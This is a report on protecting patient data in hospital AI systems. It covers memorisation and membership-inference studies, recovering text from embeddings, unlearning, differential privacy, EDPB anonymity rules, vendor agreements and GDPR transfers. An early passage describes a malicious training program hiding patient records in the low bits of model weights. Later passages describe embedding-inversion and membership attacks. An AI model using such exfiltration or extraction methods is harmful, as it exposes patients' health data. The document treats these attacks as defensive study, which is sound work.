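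For a neural network, the checker has to test what the model reveals about patients. She can try known attacks, such as checking whether the model responds differently to data from patients it was trained on and data from similar patients it has never seen. This requires the training data, a comparable group of other patients, substantial computing power and skills that few output checkers have. GRAIMATTER, a British project that published recommendations in 2022, advised researchers and environment staff to plan these tests before training starts, because retraining may be the only option if the model fails.

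A good result shows only that the attacks she tried did not work. Someone may invent a better one next year, when the model could already be on thousands of computers. A dishonest researcher could also hide data in the model. In 2017 Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a malicious training program can write records into the last digits of a model's weights with hardly any loss of accuracy. In a model with ten million four-byte weights, using the last byte of each would make room for ten megabytes of patient data, or 100,000 patients at 100 bytes each.

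The checker can remove data hidden this way by rounding the weights, and she can insist on running the training code herself. Often it is best not to export the model at all. The researcher can export its accuracy figures instead, or the environment can host the model and let approved users query it. The Irish hospital can move its own sepsis model from the research server to the ward without the model ever leaving the hospital.

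Output checks also can't show that a project had permission to use the records. The dispute over Foresight, a model trained on NHS data inside a secure environment, was about that permission.

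## Patient data in logs, search indexes and model weights

Larkfield's AI systems leave patient data in places that nobody set up to hold patient records. Some copies, such as error reports, contain readable notes. Search indexes and model weights consist of numbers, but someone may be able to recover part of the notes from them. Larkfield has to find each copy, decide how long to keep it and know how to delete it.

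### Copies that inventories miss

Neither law sets a maximum number of days for keeping these copies, so the periods in this table are suggestions.

| Copy | Is it PHI or personal data? | How long to keep it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Yes, if they concern an identifiable patient | A few weeks, to investigate faults | Automatic expiry, at the hospital and at the vendor |
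| Error traces | Yes, if they include patient values | Until engineers fix the fault | Expiry in the error-tracking software, plus any tickets and emails that quote the trace |
| Evaluation sets | Yes, unless truly de-identified or anonymous | As long as the team uses them to compare models, with a yearly review | Delete the file and every analyst's copy |
| Caches | Yes | Minutes or hours | Automatic expiry, and clearing when the record changes |
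| Search indexes | Yes, in practice | As long as staff need to search the notes | Delete the patient's passages, then rebuild the index |
| Model weights | It depends on what someone could recover | While the model is in use, plus one earlier version as a fallback | Delete every version, and retrain if the hospital still needs a model |

A response that a doctor relied on may belong in the patient's chart, where medical records law may forbid deleting it. Larkfield should save the response in the chart and let the copy in the prompt log expire.

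Error traces are easy to forget because they appear only when something goes wrong. If the summary tool crashes on a very long note, the error-tracking software may save the whole note, and an engineer may then paste it into a support ticket. As with the container's log, Larkfield can limit the trace to two fixed fields, the type of error and the line of code.

A *cache* keeps recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. In March 2023 a fault in caching software let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. A hospital's cache should store each answer under both the user and the patient, so that "What is she allergic to?" never returns another patient's allergies.

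The GDPR limits how long personal data can be kept, but engineers want to test each new model on the same evaluation set for years to tell whether it has improved. They also like to include hard cases, and those patients are often the most recognisable. The Irish hospital can probably justify keeping an evaluation set while it still uses it to compare models, but it should pseudonymise the records and write down each year why it still needs them.

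Deleting a note from the record system doesn't remove it from the search index. Many vector databases only mark an entry as deleted and keep its vector until the next rebuild. Backups may hold the entry for months longer. Larkfield needs a list linking each patient to her passages in the index to find them when she asks for their deletion.

### Recovering text from a search index

A search index can represent a passage as an *embedding*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A human reader can't interpret the numbers, but embedding is not a form of encryption.

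In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University showed that text can be recovered from its embedding. Their program guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the target and corrects the guess, repeating these steps many times. It recovered 92% of ordinary 32-*token* passages exactly (tokens are words or parts of words). They also tested it on short passages from clinical notes, to which they had added invented names. It recovered only about a quarter of these passages exactly but got 89% of the full names right, which matters more for privacy law.

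These passages were much shorter than the ones hospitals usually index, and the attacker needed access to the model that had produced the embeddings. That requirement now offers less protection, because in 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues, also at Cornell, translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one and then inferred information about the underlying documents, including medical records.

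Embeddings of coded records, which contain diagnosis and drug codes but no sentences, may reveal less. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect sensitive diagnoses from such embeddings, and it did no better than chance. This result is only moderately reassuring, because the model that produced the embeddings predicted those diagnoses better than chance when it was given the same parts of a record and generated the rest. The classifier may therefore have missed information that the embeddings contained.

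Whether text can be recovered from embeddings matters little for Larkfield's summary tool. The language model has to read the passages that a search finds, so the index normally stores the readable text next to each embedding. A thief who copied the index could read that text directly, without having to recover it from the embeddings. Dhiman lists such recovery as a risk that remains even in a well-designed clinical assistant.

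### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has *memorised* a training record when someone can recover particular parts of that record from the model. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a record and see whether it continues with the same words. A common criterion is a match of 30 consecutive tokens.

Clinical data make this test hard to interpret. If a record mentions insulin and a foot ulcer, a good model will predict diabetes even if the patient was not in its training data. Hospital notes also contain many stock phrases, which a model can reproduce without memorizing any patient's record. Researchers therefore need to compare the results with those for patients they kept out of the training data, or with those from the same model before training.

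A cleaner method is to add a random marker, called a *canary*, to each training record. Because the marker is unrelated to the patient's illness, a model that predicts it better than chance has memorized something about that patient's record.

*Membership inference* is the narrower task of determining whether a given person's record was in the training data. The test gives each candidate a score, typically based on how well the model predicts their record. Researchers often summarise the results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC is an average, a test with a poor AUROC can still identify a few unusual patients with near certainty. A better measure is the share of members the test flags when it wrongly flags very few non-members.

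### Results for models trained on clinical notes

In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues found that simple probes recovered little patient information from BERT, an early language model, after it was trained on clinical notes. Models that generate text have since leaked more of their training data.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two open models with eight billion parameters to suggest diagnoses. They used 10,000 of 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System for training and the rest for validation and testing. They left the identifiers in the records so that they could count how many the models reproduced.

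Training helped with the medical task, raising the accuracy of one model's first suggestion from 48.6% to 54.8%. But across 10,000 responses, the same model reproduced 3,192 pieces of PHI that matched the original notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to doctors, since Li and colleagues' example is a signature on a report.

The other model reproduced more text when the researchers gave it more of the record. Given 50 tokens from a record, it reproduced a 30-token stretch 4.6% of the time, and this rose to 30.5% with 500 tokens. Before training on the patients' notes, the model already had a match rate of 8.8% with 500 tokens, presumably because so much clinical text is formulaic. The training accounts for the other 22 percentage points or so.

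Memorised text can also come out by accident, so the risk isn't limited to attackers who already have 500 tokens of a patient's record and know a good deal about her. Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, asked a small model trained on radiology reports to complete part of a report, and it reproduced the size of a finding, 24 × 17 mm. For some other prompts, it continued into the next patient's report from the training file. A radiologist using a tool like that could see another patient's data without doing anything wrong.

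Three common precautions are weaker than they look. One is to stop training before the model starts to *overfit*, which means improving on its training data while getting worse on other data. At Yale, memorisation rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A team that stopped training when accuracy peaked would already have a model that repeated patients' notes.

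Identifiers can be removed before training, but detection software can miss some of them. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped with the source notes and found 30 pieces of PHI that the software had missed. They also found 98 details that fall outside the usual definitions of PHI but are still sensitive, such as alcohol abuse and a death in the family.

Engineers also remove duplicates, because models memorise repeated text more readily. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-duplicate can add as much as 0.8 times what an exact copy adds to memorisation, and that standard deduplication software leaves near-duplicates in place. The study looked at general models. The problem is likely to be worse with hospital notes, because doctors often copy yesterday's note and change a few lines, so a patient's month-long stay may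 produce 30 versions of the same paragraph.

### Results for models trained on coded records

Models trained on coded records have leaked much less. Two recent studies used models that predict the next event in a patient's history, with data from MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified database from a Boston hospital.

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on a model called EHRMamba2. Given only a patient's age and similar basic facts, the model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis in enough of its generated histories to meet the 30% threshold. Given the first 50 codes of a record, it flagged 202 patients for mental illness and was correct for 72% of them, but it identified only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis. Membership scores for 10,000 patients showed no statistically significant separation between those whose records were in the training data and those whose records were not,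 even with 1,024 tokens of each record.

A correct prediction can come from sound medical reasoning rather than a leak. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell. But it also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories it generated for a 48-year-old who had gone to the emergency department with a history of falls and left soon afterwards. Little in the prompt justified that prediction, so the researchers marked the case for further checks.

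Tonekaboni and colleagues next changed the patient's age to see whether the prediction held. They reasoned that a prediction that fails after a small change in a personal detail depends on memorized data about one person. The results need careful interpretation because some illnesses vary with age. In one example, the predicted risk of alcohol abuse fell for older people, which the researchers attributed to a general pattern.

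They also tested patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two rare codes led the model to predict a sensitive condition with high likelihood. Both codes were psychiatric or drug-related, so a general association with the condition, rather than memorisation, may explain the result. Still, rare records deserve separate tests. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of attacks on healthcare models, notes that models memorise rare and unique text far more than common text.

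Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, were better able to tell memory from medical reasoning. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 patients and compared its behaviour on those patients with its behaviour on others it had never seen. They ran three tests:

- The model tried to reproduce a stretch of 100 tokens from each of 3,000 training patients and 3,000 other patients. It did better on the training patients by at most 0.7 percentage points.
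- The researchers gave it just enough of a record to single out one patient with depression, leaving the diagnosis out. At its best stage of training, it generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so training gave no advantage.
- In a separate copy of the model, each training patient had a random marker, A or B. The AUROC for guessing the marker rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549, and stayed at chance for patients outside the training data.

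The marker test shows that the model memorised something about its patients as a group, but too little to expose any one of them reliably. The researchers also ran the test on a model they had deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients. The test recovered the markers almost perfectly, which shows that it can detect strong memorisation. The result also suggests a risk for hospitals that train large models on small groups of patients, such as people with one rare disease.

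Neither study shows that coded records are safe in general. Both used data from one hospital, and the model in the marker test is tiny by current standards. The Yale models were far larger, learned from far fewer patients and read free text with names in it, and any of these differences could help explain the contrasting results. Larkfield's sepsis model takes in about two dozen numbers and can't reproduce a note. The risk would be much higher if Larkfield or its vendor trained a language model on patients' notes.

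### What a positive membership test proves

Suppose a membership test flags 10% of the people whose records were in the training data and 1% of everyone else. How far someone can trust a flag depends on how many of the candidates were members to begin with. Here is the calculation for 10,000 candidates:

| | 1% were members | Half were members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 5,000 |
| Members flagged | 10 | 500 |
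| Non-members flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10 ÷ 109 ≈ 9% | 500 ÷ 550 ≈ 91% |

The model and the test are the same in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99 in one column and from 1:1 to 10:1 in the other. A hospital could therefore accurately tell its regulator that 91% of flags are wrong, and a critic could just as accurately say that 91% are right.

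A regulator should therefore ask who would realistically run the test, and on whom. An insurer testing everyone on a list of Ohio residents matches the first column. A former colleague who knows that a woman spent a week in hospital last spring, but not which hospital, may be closer to the second. Someone who already knows she was at Larkfield in a year when the team trained on nearly every admission learns almost nothing if the test flags her.

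The regulator should also ask what membership in the training data would reveal about a person. For Larkfield's sepsis model, it means the person was once an inpatient, but if a model were trained only on patients of an addiction clinic, membership would effectively reveal an addiction diagnosis.

The test misses 90% of members, but some patients may be at greater risk than others. If the ten people flagged in the first column are always the ones with rare diseases, their risk is much higher than the overall rate suggests.

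### When the EDPB treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous model weights, so a hospital can keep or share them freely. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a finished model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The Board answered that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that such models are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each one separately.

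A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about any patient in its training data is "insignificant", taking into account the means reasonably likely to be used. This covers both extracting the data directly from the model and obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident. A model built to give out information about people in its training data can never count as anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

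A regulator may require less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for one that anybody can download. This favours keeping the sepsis model inside the Irish hospital. But a regulator will also consider unintended disclosure, such as theft of the weights, so a filter on the model's answers isn't enough.

A hospital has to prove its case with documents. The EDPB suggests keeping records of how the team chose and reduced the training data, whether it used differential privacy, who tested the model and how, and the ratio of training data to parameters. The model with 49.5 million parameters was trained on about 290 million tokens of patient history, or nearly six per parameter. The version that recovered its markers perfectly was trained on 0.4% as many patients.

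If the documents don't show that the hospital took effective measures, the regulator can find that the hospital failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record. For Larkfield, writing a few pages while the team builds the sepsis model would take far less work than reconstructing the evidence three years later.

The Opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If personal data remain in such a model, a hospital should make an appropriate check, before deploying it, of where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This rule seems generous to developers because it lets them keep the benefit of data they had no right to use, although the regulator can still act against the training itself.

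The Opinion is not binding in the way a statute is. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025) explains that national regulators must take "utmost account" of it, and that a case may end in a binding decision by the board. Jambert and De Cicco both work for the board's secretariat.

Regulators do not seem to have applied the anonymity test to a clinical model yet. In May 2025 a German appeal court in Cologne drew on the Opinion when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts, but that dispute was about legitimate interests. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had told several technology companies not to train AI on health data and other special categories unless they fully comply with the GDPR. The statement was not addressed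 to hospitals, but it suggests that the Irish hospital's regulator is paying attention to the subject.

The Opinion relied on the 2014 criteria, which the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation would replace. Under the draft, the same model might be personal data for the Irish hospital but anonymous for an independent university. The EDPB does not expect organisations to redo dataset assessments they made under the 2014 criteria.

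### Erasure requests

Article 17 of the GDPR gives patients a right to erasure in certain cases, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. HIPAA gives patients no such right. An Irish patient usually can't have her chart deleted, because the hospital needs it for her care and may have a legal duty to keep it. Those reasons don't generally cover the prompt log or the old training file, so she may be able to have her data erased from them. Larkfield normally has one month to respond to a request.

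The patient may also object to retraining under Article 21 of the GDPR if the hospital relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The hospital must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. It can easily leave her record out of next year's training file, but removing the record's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

If a model is anonymous, it contains no personal data to erase. Otherwise, the most reliable way to erase a patient's data is to delete the model and train a new one without that data. Retraining a sepsis model with a couple of dozen inputs might take an afternoon, plus the time to test the new version before it is used on the ward. Retraining a large language model could cost more than the hospital's annual software budget.

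Planning for deletion from the start can reduce the amount of retraining. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into groups, training a separate small model on each group and combining their predictions. To remove a patient, the team retrains only the model for her group. If Larkfield divided 40,000 admissions into 20 groups, it would retrain on about 2,000. But if 5% of patients have sepsis, each small model would learn from only about 100 cases and would probably miss patients the full model would have caught.

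*Approximate unlearning* adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. It takes much less computation than retraining, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on language models and found that, on average, 21% of the material meant to be removed remained. When they then stored each weight with less precision, a routine way to save memory, the share rose to 83%. The methods had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change.

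Training the model on other material doesn't erase what it memorised earlier either. Li and colleagues took a model that had memorised medical text and trained it further on exam questions. With the longest prompts, 87% of the guideline passages memorised by the model before or after this training were memorised at both points. The guidelines were public, but there is no obvious reason why patients' notes would be lost faster.

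Removing a patient's data from a model can create new risks for that patient and for those who remain. Anyone with both the old and new versions of the model can compare them to learn about the removed patient, so Larkfield should destroy the old version everywhere, including in its image registry and backups. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that when they removed the records most exposed to membership inference and retrained the model, other records became exposed in their place.

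Larkfield should not promise patients that it can remove their data from a model unless it is prepared to retrain the model. It can promise to delete the readable copies, leave their data out of future training and replace the current model by a stated date.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits, in advance, how much any one record can affect a model. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training method M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

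P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. ε (epsilon) measures the possible loss of privacy, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Engineers usually set δ far below one divided by the number of records.

The standard way to train such a model is to calculate how each record would change the weights, cap the size of that change, and add random noise before updating the model. The cap prevents an unusual patient from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

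The formula also limits membership tests. If a test flags 1% of non-members, it can flag at most about e^ε × 1% of members, leaving δ aside. The labels in this table are those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues:

| ε | e^ε | Their label | Most members a test can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | Very strong | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | Strong | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | Moderate | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | Weak | No useful limit |

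The test in the earlier calculation flagged 10% of members and 1% of non-members, a ratio of ten. No test could reach that ratio against a model trained with ε below about 2.3, because e^2.3 is roughly 10. This limit is a stronger assurance than passing an attack test, because it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models to recognise 14 labels, most of them abnormalities such as pneumonia, in 20,883 chest X-ray reports. They measured performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of findings a model catches with the share of its reported findings that are correct. Ordinary training of the whole model scored 0.96. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation and needs less noise for differential privacy, scored 0.90. With that method and differential privacy at ε = 10,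 the best score was 0.89.

The noise reduced performance by only 0.01, while the less demanding method that made adding it feasible reduced performance by 0.06. A hospital that chose the private model over the best ordinary one would therefore lose 0.07. The paper's abstract describes the private model as having "strong privacy protection", but ε = 10 is weak on the paper's own scale, and the formula guarantees almost nothing at that level.

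Results for other clinical tasks vary. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reported in 2024 that differential privacy with an ε of about 8 lowered the AUROC of a model trained on more than 190,000 chest X-rays from about 0.90 to 0.87. In 2021, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found much larger losses when they predicted deaths in intensive care under strict privacy settings. Differential privacy also reduced the influence of smaller patient groups in their study, as one would expect when training limits the effect of unusual records.

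Some researchers defend large values of ε, even though these give weak formal guarantees. Alexander Ziller and colleagues showed in 2024 that even a very weak guarantee can prevent known attacks from reconstructing medical images, with hardly any loss of accuracy. This is a reasonable argument for adding some noise instead of none. It doesn't justify telling a regulator that the mathematics protects every patient, because when ε is that large, the evidence of protection comes from testing attacks, as it does for any other model.

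Before relying on a stated ε, Larkfield would also have to check whether it covers a single record or a whole patient, and how often the model is retrained. If the guarantee applies to one record, a patient with six admissions could have six times the stated ε. Privacy losses also add up each time the team retrains on the same patients. If it does so every month at ε = 1, simple addition gives a total of up to 12 after a year.

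The effect of noise on patients matters more than its effect on the model's score. Suppose noise reduced the sepsis model's detection rate from 80 to 76 cases in every 100. Four more of every 100 patients with sepsis would then get no alert. That harm would outweigh the privacy benefit, because the model holds few details about anyone and never leaves the hospital. Noise would be easier to justify for a language model trained on psychiatric notes and shared with other hospitals.

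### Leaks through permitted answers

Isolation and access roles control which records a program may open, but they don't protect a patient's details once those are part of a model that staff are allowed to use. If a vendor had trained the summary tool on old Larkfield notes, a doctor could ask about her own patient and get a summary containing a sentence the tool had memorised from another patient's chart. The audit trail would show nothing unusual, because the doctor had permission to ask, the container made no forbidden connection, and nobody opened the other patient's record.

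A filter on the tool's answers can catch some memorised patient data, such as a record number or a name that doesn't match the current patient, but it is much less likely to catch a description of a family tragedy or a rare combination of illnesses. A memorised measurement in the wrong patient's summary is also clinically dangerous, because the doctor may act on it.

A model can also reveal too much without having memorised anything. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, a study of models that write notes from medical consultations, found that they include inappropriate details about other people, such as the patient's relatives. Some did so even when their output stated that such details should be left out. If a patient mentions her brother's drug addiction, it may end up in the note, where everyone with access to her chart can read about it. The doctor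 therefore has to check the draft before signing it.

The simplest way to prevent a language model from leaking memorized patient data is not to train it on identifiable notes when the tool can retrieve the notes it needs. Larkfield's summary tool can work from passages it retrieves for each request, so the usual access checks apply and staff can correct or delete a note without changing the model.

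## Outside vendors and transfers abroad

Larkfield runs the sepsis model on its own servers, but its summary tool sends patients' notes to an American company. Once a note leaves the hospital, its safety depends on the vendor's security and on the contract.

### Who can read one note

A doctor in Ohio asks for a summary of the pneumonia patient's notes, and it appears about ten seconds later. In that time the notes have passed through several companies' systems:

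| Where the notes are | Company | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Record system | Larkfield, and the system's supplier if its engineers have remote access | The whole chart |
| The internet | Telephone and network companies | Encrypted data and the vendor's address |
| The vendor's entry point | A network-security company, if the vendor uses one | The notes, if this company decrypts the vendor's traffic |
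| Model server | The vendor, on machines it rents from a cloud company | The notes; the cloud company's administrators might also be able to read them |
| Safety checks and logs | The vendor, and any contractors who review flagged prompts | The notes and the summary, for as long as the log lasts |

The summary then returns by the same route.

A hospital may not know that its vendor's network-security company also handles its notes. OpenAI, for example, uses a Cloudflare service to decrypt requests to its American and European addresses within the chosen region. Larkfield should ask its vendor for a list of every company that can decrypt the notes, because notes described as "encrypted in transit" may be decrypted by a company other than the vendor.

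### What the contracts must contain

An American hospital that gives PHI to a vendor without a business associate agreement breaks HIPAA even if no data leaks. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic, in North Carolina, paid $750,000 after it gave a vendor the X-rays of about 17,300 patients without such an agreement.

HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists ten things the agreement must contain, and Article 28 of the GDPR has its own list for contracts with processors. Both laws require the vendor to limit its use of the data, protect them and bind its subcontractors to the same duties. The main differences are these:

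| Subject | Business associate agreement | Article 28 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the data | Only as the agreement permits; it may let the vendor use PHI for its own management and legal duties | Only on the hospital's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise |
| Description of the work | Permitted and required uses | Also the duration, the kinds of data and the groups of people |
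| Subcontractors | Hospital need not approve them | Hospital must authorise them, individually or in general with a chance to object |
| Inspection | Vendor opens its books to HHS | Vendor gives the hospital evidence and allows audits |
| Patients' rights | Copies, corrections and lists of disclosures | All GDPR rights, including erasure and objection |
| End of the contract | Return or destroy PHI, if feasible | Delete or return the data, as the hospital chooses, unless EU or national law requires storage |
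| Serious violations | Hospital may end the contract | No required clause on ending the contract |

One contract can satisfy both laws if it uses the stricter term from each row. Larkfield also needs an Article 28 contract between its two companies, because the Ohio company is a processor when it works on Irish records.

The hospital remains responsible after signing the contract. Under section 164.504(e), reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a hospital breaks the rule if it knows of a pattern of serious violations by its vendor and takes no reasonable steps to stop them.

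Vendors usually write the first draft of the agreement. In a standard agreement that OpenAI issued in November 2024, the customer accepts that everything it sends is the minimum necessary, so the customer is responsible if it sends too much. OpenAI must report breaches "promptly", but the agreement doesn't specify a number of days. It limits OpenAI's total liability to $1 million or three times what the customer paid in the past year, whichever is greater. Lehigh Valley's settlement with its patients cost $65 million, so a hospital with a similar breach at its vendor could have to bear nearly all the cost. OpenAI may have changed these terms since, but Larkfield should look for the same three clauses in any vendor's draft.

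### Training, de-identification and stored prompts

HIPAA has no specific rule on whether a vendor may train models on a hospital's notes. A business associate may use PHI only as its agreement permits and, with few exceptions, only in ways the hospital itself could. Adjusting a model to write better summaries for Larkfield is within those limits. Training a product for all the vendor's customers is much harder to justify. A vendor might call it "proper management and administration" of its business, a phrase the regulations don't define. If the phrase covered improving anything the vendor sells, it would permit almost any use, so Larkfield's agreement should expressly forbid such training. If the vendor trained such a product on Irish notes, it would become a controller under GDPR and need its own exception under Article 9.

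By default, neither of the two large providers discussed below trains on business data sent through its API. But both would do so with the customer's permission, so Larkfield should decide who is allowed to give it.

A clause letting a vendor de-identify patient data can have the same effect as permission to train on them. HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate* explains that de-identifying PHI is itself a use of PHI, so the agreement must authorise the vendor to do it. Once the data meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, the vendor may train on them or sell them, so a single sentence allowing it to "de-identify data" could cover years of notes. HHS suggests that the agreement specify the de-identification method and how the data may be used afterwards. Larkfield could allow de-identification only for measuring the summary tool's errors, and forbid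 sale and re-identification. Under the GDPR, anonymising personal data is also processing, so a processor needs the Irish hospital's instructions to do it.

Abuse monitoring is harder to refuse. An attacker can spread a cyberattack over many innocent-looking requests, and a provider that stores nothing may not see the connection. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read them. A few approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. If Larkfield requested 400 summaries a day, a provider with 30-day retention would hold about 12,000 requests at any time, each with a patient's notes.

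Providers disagree about whether they need to hold this data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing automated checks that send it only a narrow safety signal, while the prompts stay on the customer's systems or under encryption keys the customer controls. Anthropic expected its own retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but called it essential. It has since moved some way towards OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a system, due in phases from autumn 2026, that can store monitoring data in the customer's cloud. Until then, Anthropic offers some customers zero retention.

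The second approach is better for a hospital because doctors requesting summaries pose little risk of cyberattacks. It also avoids a legal difficulty in Ireland, because a vendor that stores prompts to enforce its own policies may be acting for its own purposes, which would make it a controller for the stored copy.

A vendor's subcontractors can change without the hospital noticing. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a vendor with general authorisation to tell the hospital about each new subcontractor in advance. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, the vendor must do this actively, and updating a list on its website is not enough. HIPAA has no such requirement, so Larkfield should write one into both hospitals' contracts, with notice by email and at least 30 days to object. The American agreement should also cover hosting, training, logging and evaluation, as Dhiman recommends,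 because an agreement written for storage may not mention them.

### Current terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) contain the main retention terms. Anthropic's coverage tables and OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* list most of the excluded features. OpenAI's page on API data gives the 30-day default and the exclusion of live web search.

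| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent through the API | Not kept by default, but kept for 30 days on models such as Claude Fable 5.2 | Kept for 30 days by default; customers with PHI need one of four modified settings |
| Flagged content | Up to two years | Depends on the setting |
| Staff chat product | As the customer's administrators choose | For the length of the contract, unless the customer deletes it or chooses a shorter period |
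| Some features outside the agreement | Batch processing, stored files and code execution through the API; connectors to other services | Live web search through the API; "improved memory" and tasks triggered by connected apps in ChatGPT |

OpenAI has four settings for storing and reviewing customer data. Under *Zero Data Retention*, it stores no prompts or answers for the functions that support the setting. *Modified Abuse Monitoring* keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, but the customer can still store data for other functions. *Safety Retention* lets OpenAI store and review prompts that its software flags. Under the setting once called *Eyes Off*, OpenAI stores prompts but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI chooses the setting unless the customer has signed separate terms, so a hospital has to find out which one applies.

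Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review. A hospital that sends clinical photographs of children should ask what happens to images flagged by mistake.

A feature covered by the agreement can still store data for years. OpenAI's agreement covers search indexes, for example, but the company keeps them until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's agreement excludes stored files, and its API rejects HIPAA customers' requests that use them. But Anthropic does not block every excluded feature. In its chat product, an administrator can turn on a connector to Google Drive, and a doctor could then send PHI through it without the agreement's protection. Neither company allows PHI in support tickets, the place where an engineer reporting a failed summary is most tempted to paste it.

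The agreement a hospital needs also depends on how it buys the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* notes that Anthropic's agreement doesn't apply to services bought through another company's cloud, so the hospital would need that company's agreement instead. The hospital may also have little room to negotiate. According to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, a customer that signs up online must accept the standard agreement unchanged and can't reverse the decision in its settings.

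These terms change often. OpenAI's July 2026 guide excluded the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, but the company's more recent list includes it. Larkfield should save a dated copy of each list and check for changes before it turns on a new feature.

### "HIPAA-compliant" products

Many vendors advertise their products as "HIPAA-compliant", but the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does "not certify any persons or products", according to its *What You Should Know About OCR HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance Materials*. A hospital may pay an outside firm to evaluate its security, but HHS's *Are we required to “certify” our organization’s compliance with the standards* says the department doesn't recognise private certificates and can still find a violation after a firm has issued one.

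Compliance depends on how the hospital uses a product, including which notes it sends, who may use the tool and whether anyone reads the logs. OpenAI warns customers that accepting its agreement does not make their application compliant. A private audit can still be useful evidence if Larkfield reads the full report and checks that the audit covers the service it is buying.

### When Irish notes leave the EU

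The GDPR has separate rules for *transfers* of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board adopted in 2023, a transfer occurs when the GDPR applies to the sender's processing, the sender discloses the data or makes them available to another organisation, and that organisation is in a country outside the area.

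Under GDPR, remote access from outside the EU counts as a transfer. If the vendor's Irish subsidiary stores notes in Dublin and an engineer at its American parent opens one from Texas, the subsidiary has made a transfer. If the subsidiary handles the notes only in the EU and nobody outside can access them, using it is not a transfer, even though its parent is American.

The Irish hospital has two realistic routes for regular transfers to the United States:

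- An *adequacy decision*, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. The decision for the United States, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, covers only organisations that have joined it.
- *Standard contractual clauses*, which the Commission published in 2021. The parties sign them unchanged and must assess whether the law of the receiving country would stop the recipient from keeping its promises.

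GDPR's transfer rules also apply when the Irish hospital sends records to Larkfield's Ohio company. Non-profit hospitals generally can't join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, because the Federal Trade Commission has little authority over them, so the two companies may need standard contractual clauses. A patient's explicit consent can justify an occasional transfer, but it is a poor basis for the regular transfers needed by a tool that doctors use every day.

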